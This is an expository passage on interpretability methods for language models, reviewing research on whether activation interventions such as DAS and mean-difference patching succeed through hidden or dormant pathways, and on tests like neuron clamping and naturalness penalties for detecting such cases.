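Grant and colleagues call a state divergent if it lies outside the natural states for the class it is meant to represent. They found divergence with all three methods they examined: Boundless DAS on a seven-billion-parameter model; mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations; and reconstruction of activations by a sparse autoencoder. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones, on average, than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that divergence alone doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

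Divergence is harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. Or if later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 2 with 5 doesn't change their output, even if 5 never occurs alongside the rest of the state.

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues build a network with three later units that pass on only positive values. The network answers "A" if their sum is positive. On natural inputs of class A, the sum comes from the first or second unit, and on class B all three units output zero. They apply mean-difference patching to the two class B states. One now produces 0.25 through the first unit, as a class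 A input might. The other produces 0.5 entirely through the third unit, which no natural input activates. The network answers "A" both times, so a researcher who counts only answers would record both as successes.

A hidden pathway can also affect the answer in some contexts but not others. In an extended version of the network, the second patched state still gives "A" when a signal from the context is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, "C", when the signal is higher. On natural inputs, no signal below 1 leads to "C". Testing the patch in only a few contexts could easily miss the change to "C".

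The route matters for a mechanism claim, but not if a developer claims only that adding a vector makes the model answer "A".

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described how DAS can succeed by such a route. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x, using three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The first unit, h₁, also equals x but does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

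Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h₃ gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ instead replaces their sum. The sum rises from 1 to 5, and the increase of 4 is split equally between the two units, giving the state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry x, but the swap works because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ affects the output, and neither unit does both.

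They then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. To choose "Mary" over "John", the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. Yet DAS found a direction in the MLP's activations along which swapping removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured by logit difference.

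The activation has 3,072 numbers and the MLP's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in these dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so an intervention can succeed without relying on anything the MLP had learned.

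They expect the problem to be common. When one component sends information to a much later one, the MLPs in between usually receive it too. Each MLP is then likely to have one direction that varies with the information and another that could alter the output, and DAS can combine the two. They found similar directions for recalled facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, and showed that the method Meng and colleagues used to edit facts is nearly equivalent there to intervening on one direction in layers 20 to 35. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

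Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions will be common. They see these directions as ordinary facts about the geometry of a network's states and reject the word "illusion". They also object to the evidence from GPT-2, where the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. However, the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7% fall large for one component, because several components normally contribute to the signal and three with this effect would reverse the answer.

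Wu and colleagues point out that each direction in the experiment on recalled facts was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the source's answer. This is a good criticism, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentences.

Another objection is that the test for illusions rejects good directions. Wu and colleagues take the h₃ direction in the toy network, remove the part that can't affect the output, and swap along the remainder. The output rises from 1 to only 1.8, so h₃ seems illusory too. But the remainder is shorter than a unit vector, so swapping along it moves the state too little. When the remainder is rescaled to length 1, the output rises to the full 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because the network has only one output and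 only one direction can affect it, so the toy network is too small to show whether the test works.

The disagreement also concerns which parts of a network count as units. The toy network's output depends only on the sum 2h₂ + h₃, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units would make the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix parts that do different jobs, such as an MLP and the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). If an MLP counts as a unit, the claim that it carries the name signal is about what it does on ordinary inputs, and swapping the whole MLP tests that claim better than swapping a direction that DAS selected for its effect.

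### Planting pathways in four language models

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knows which successes in a real model come from hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

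They intervened on the residual stream and planted 24 units in an MLP two or four layers later. Each unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the MLP's input and u is a fixed direction. They set b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 4.0 and b is 4.2, the unit is silent on every prompt, but an intervention that raises u · x to 5.2 gives it an activation of 1.0. Half the units push towards the answer that a researcher might expect from the intervention or in a random direction unrelated to it, depending on whether u is a direction in which natural states vary, and the other half push at random.

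The planted units act on the output in four ways.

| Kind of pathway | What the planted units drive | What is unusual when they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The answer directly | Units that are otherwise always off |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some neurons leave their natural range |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons | Only the combination of their values |

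Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-state swaps, mean-difference patching and several kinds of DAS, then reran the model after each one with the planted units switched off. An intervention had succeeded through the wrong pathway if it produced the intended answer but the answer changed back without the planted units. Many of the interventions were deliberately exaggerated, with some DAS swaps scaled to four times their normal size, so the total number of these successes is weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary practice.

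### Distance from natural states

A researcher who suspects a hidden pathway might first check how unusual the altered state is. Liu and Chen measured this by the distance to the nearest natural state and by local PCA, which measures how far a state lies from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success by the wrong route than to a randomly chosen genuine success. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

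On the pronoun task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that successes by the wrong route tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that with planted units, a small change is enough to change the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. However, Liu and Chen chose how strong to make the planted units. With weaker units, successes by the wrong route would need larger changes, and distance might be more informative.

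They also tested a method from Grant and colleagues, which takes the unnatural part of a state, adds it to natural states and measures how much the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 and depended heavily on the model, task and pathway.

### Clamping the later neurons

The alternative that Liu and Chen propose looks at what happens after the intervention. They record each later neuron's range over natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention and clamp every later neuron to its range. If LD is the logit difference between the two possible answers after the intervention and LD_clamped is the difference after clamping, the score is

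max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / typical natural |LD|.

Suppose an intervention makes the model favour "are" by 3.0, clamping reduces this to 0.5, and the model typically favours its answer by 4.0 on natural prompts. The score is (3.0 − 0.5)/4.0, or about 0.63. Divergence that has no effect on later layers scores zero.

Clamping identified interventions that succeeded by the wrong route with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijack and distributed pathways, in every model and on both tasks. These pathways push individual neurons outside their natural range, which is what clamping corrects, so Liu and Chen treat the result as a check that the method works as designed. For silent pathways, clamping does almost the same thing as switching off the planted units, which is how Liu and Chen defined the correct answer.

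In-range pathways are a harder test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Clamping can fail here because it limits each number separately. It leaves the state c + (r, r) unchanged, for example, because both numbers are within their natural ranges, even though the state lies outside the disc. Liu and Chen therefore also tried moving each layer's activation to a surface fitted to nearby natural activations before clamping. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but on Qwen's pronoun task it scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

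Results for individual configurations were also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of successes by the wrong route fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They draw their conclusions from averages over many configurations, which are steadier.

### What DAS learns when a shortcut exists

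Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer. The ranges cover silent, hijack and distributed pathways. "Restricted DAS" could not use either the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural states vary most.

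| Model | Pronouns, DAS | Verbs, DAS | Pronouns, restricted DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 76–89 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 92–98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | almost 100 |

DAS used the planted pathways much more for pronouns than for verbs, perhaps because the model's own signal for verbs is stronger and so easier to find. This supports Makelov and colleagues' concern that training DAS to produce the answer will lead it to use a hidden pathway if that is the easiest way. A high interchange intervention accuracy doesn't show whether this has happened.

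Restricted DAS succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples, and nearly all of these successes came from planted pathways. On verb examples in the Pythia models, it succeeded about as often, but the pathways dominated in only 20% to 51% of its successes. Some of the real signal for verbs probably lies outside the excluded directions, so success with restricted DAS doesn't prove that a hidden pathway is involved.

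### The same test on unmodified models

Planted pathways show what DAS does when a shortcut exists, but not how often real models contain one. To estimate that, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to models without planted units. They counted a success as suspect if its score exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than the model's typical preference. For any of the standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

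Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. About 30% of its successes on the verb task were suspect when it excluded only the one or four most variable directions and the direction DAS had already found (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). In Pythia-6.9B, with one direction excluded, none of 2,232 successes were suspect. The rate of suspect successes therefore differed between models as well as between methods. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of verb examples in Qwen on average, and all the suspect cases came from one position and layer. In those cases, the intervention pushed neurons that are active on natural prompts beyond their usual range.

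Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there were no planted units to switch off as a check. Later layers may also compensate for clamping in ways that exaggerate its effect. The natural ranges were measured on the benchmark's own prompts, which follow a few templates. A neuron that goes outside its range on those prompts might still be within its range on ordinary text, so the intervention could be using a route that Qwen uses elsewhere.

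The low rates for the other interventions don't rule out successes by the wrong route. In the models with planted units, the threshold of 1 caught 80% to 94% of such successes through silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position in the prompt, and only about half of the later layers in the two largest models. The results are good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom depend on individual neurons at that position leaving their range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of activations.

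### Keeping swapped states natural

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, since everything a layer passes on at a given position goes through it. In GPT-2, a direction there reversed the model's preference on average, and removing the part of it that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads hardly weakened the effect. This is a sensible precaution against the illusion they describe, in which the signal bypasses the MLP being studied. But Liu and Chen also intervened on the residual stream, and DAS still found their planted pathways, because an unnatural state can activate something later in the network even when it is introduced at a bottleneck.

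Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty to DAS's training. For each swap, they average natural states that have the combination of variable values the swapped state should have, and penalise the swapped state's distance from this average. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS produced more natural states and was just as accurate. In a simulation, a version of the penalty also helped the learned directions work on classes not used to train them.

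The penalty needs natural examples of the right combination. The dataset for Boundless DAS contained few, so Grant and colleagues had to generate some. If two variables always occur together, as x₁ and x₂ did in the toy functions f and g, there are no natural examples of one without the other. The penalty also acts on the altered state, where Liu and Chen found that closeness to natural states is a poor sign of genuine success. Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

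Liu and Chen apply the penalty later in the network, to the distance between subsequent MLP activations and natural ones for the intended answer. On GPT-2's pronoun task, planted pathways dominated at least 98.5% of DAS's successes without the penalty and less than 5% with it, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. For restricted DAS, the penalty made success rarer, but planted pathways still dominated 92–100% of the remaining successes, presumably because DAS had no genuine route available. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on the larger models.

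### How flexible the search may be

DAS redescribes a state using a rotation, which is a fairly simple map. Some researchers want more flexible maps because a network may not store every variable along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. Roughly, if every input produces a different state, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and produce a new state that leads to the required answer.

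They confirmed this on language models with random, untrained weights. These models can't do the indirect object task, yet a flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, which came from what the map itself had learned. As training progressed, a simpler map was enough. This suggests fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model as a control, to see how much of the accuracy remains. Makelov and colleagues succeeded with random MLP weights, so the control is worth running even for a single direction.

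There is also evidence that DAS can find variables that matter on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used it to predict whether a model would answer correctly after changes such as names in another language or prices in lira instead of dollars. They copied the variable's value from the new input into runs on inputs the model had answered correctly. If the output followed the model's answer to the new input, they predicted that this answer was right. Across five tasks, the average AUROC was 13.84% higher than with earlier methods.

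A direction that worked only on its training examples would be unlikely to predict this well. But the test doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. In the toy network, h₁ always holds the correct value of x, so a swap that reads h₁ and acts through h₂ would give the right output for every new x. A researcher would still have to examine the later layers, for instance by clamping them, to check which pathway the swap uses.
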